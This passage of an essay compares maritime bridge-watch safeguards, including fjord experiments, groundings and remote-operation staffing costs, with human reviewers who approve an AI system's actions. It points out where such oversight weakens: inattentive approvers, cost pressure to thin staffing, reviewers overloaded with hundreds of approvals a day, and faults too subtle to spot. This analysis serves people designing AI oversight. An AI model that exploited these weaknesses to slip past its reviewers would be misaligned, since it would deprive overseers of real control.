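Counting how often operators step in could also mislead an auditor. In the fjord experiment, the officer who took over in seven of the eight situations caught every unsafe plan, but so would someone who took over every time without looking. An operator who never steps in might have a perfect system or might not be watching. To tell attentive operators from inattentive ones, an auditor has to review a sample of their decisions and judge whether each was right. This is also true of people who approve an AI system's actions.

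The last lesson concerns cost. Intrada's ships had to compete with ships that carried smaller crews, and governments never agreed on a rule that would have made every owner hire a third watchkeeping officer. A shore centre gives owners a strong incentive to add ships to each operator's desk. To staff one desk round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. Comparing this with a two-watchkeeper ship whose officers spend eight weeks aboard and four at home gives:

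| Who keeps watch | Watchkeepers employed per ship |
|---|---|
| Master and mate aboard | 3 |
| Shore operator with one ship | 4.2 |
| Shore operator with three ships | 1.4 |
| Shore operator with six ships | 0.7 |

With one ship per operator, the owner would employ more watchkeepers than before. The saving starts with the second ship and grows with each one after that. An owner might still save on other crew, and wages ashore may differ, but a centre that limits each operator to one or two ships will have higher costs than a competitor that allows six. A company that hires enough people to check its AI system's work carefully would also have higher costs than its competitors, unless they had to do the same.

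### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the groundings involved severe sleepiness, caused by conditions few office workers share. Officers on six-on, six-off watches live where they work and seldom get a full night's sleep. Someone who reviews an AI system's decisions by day and goes home in the evening is much less likely to fall asleep. Working a night shift would bring back some of that risk, but not the months of broken sleep.

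The accidents in which the officer was awake are more relevant to such a reviewer, but the evidence from them is weaker. Scot Carrier's second officer had been drinking, and nobody has established what Solong's master was doing in the 47 minutes before the collision. The record of bridge accidents is therefore good evidence of how safeguards decay, but much weaker evidence of how well a rested, sober person watches a reliable machine.

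Ships also leave a lot of time to recover. Danio, for example, took more than three hours to reach the rocks after its officer missed a course correction. A watch alarm that waits up to 12 minutes can still be useful at that pace, but it would be useless for software that can delete a database or transfer money within seconds of making a mistake. Software can, however, wait for permission before each risky step, though this causes some delay, while a ship under way keeps moving as its officer thinks. The closest a ship comes to such a pause is the fallback state in the autonomous ships code, and even a stopped ship can drift or get in another's way.

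Workload may differ just as much. A lone watchkeeper has too little to do, whereas a person who approves an AI system's actions may have too much. With 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has 72 seconds for each. The deck officers in the fjord had about that long for each situation, and they misjudged many of the complex ones even though each officer handled only eight situations. Extra tasks might keep a bored officer awake but would make an overloaded reviewer perform worse. Remote operators could face both problems on the same shift, with nothing to do for hours until two ships need help at once.

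On most of the ships that ran aground, keeping the officer awake and attentive would have been enough, because any qualified officer who looked at the chart would have seen what was wrong and known which way to turn. Someone reviewing an AI system's work might be attentive, have enough time, and still not recognise a mistake, such as one subtle fault in thousands of lines of code. An officer can tell that an autopilot has strayed by comparing the ship's position with its planned track, but for much of what an AI system produces, the reviewer has nothing similar to compare it with.
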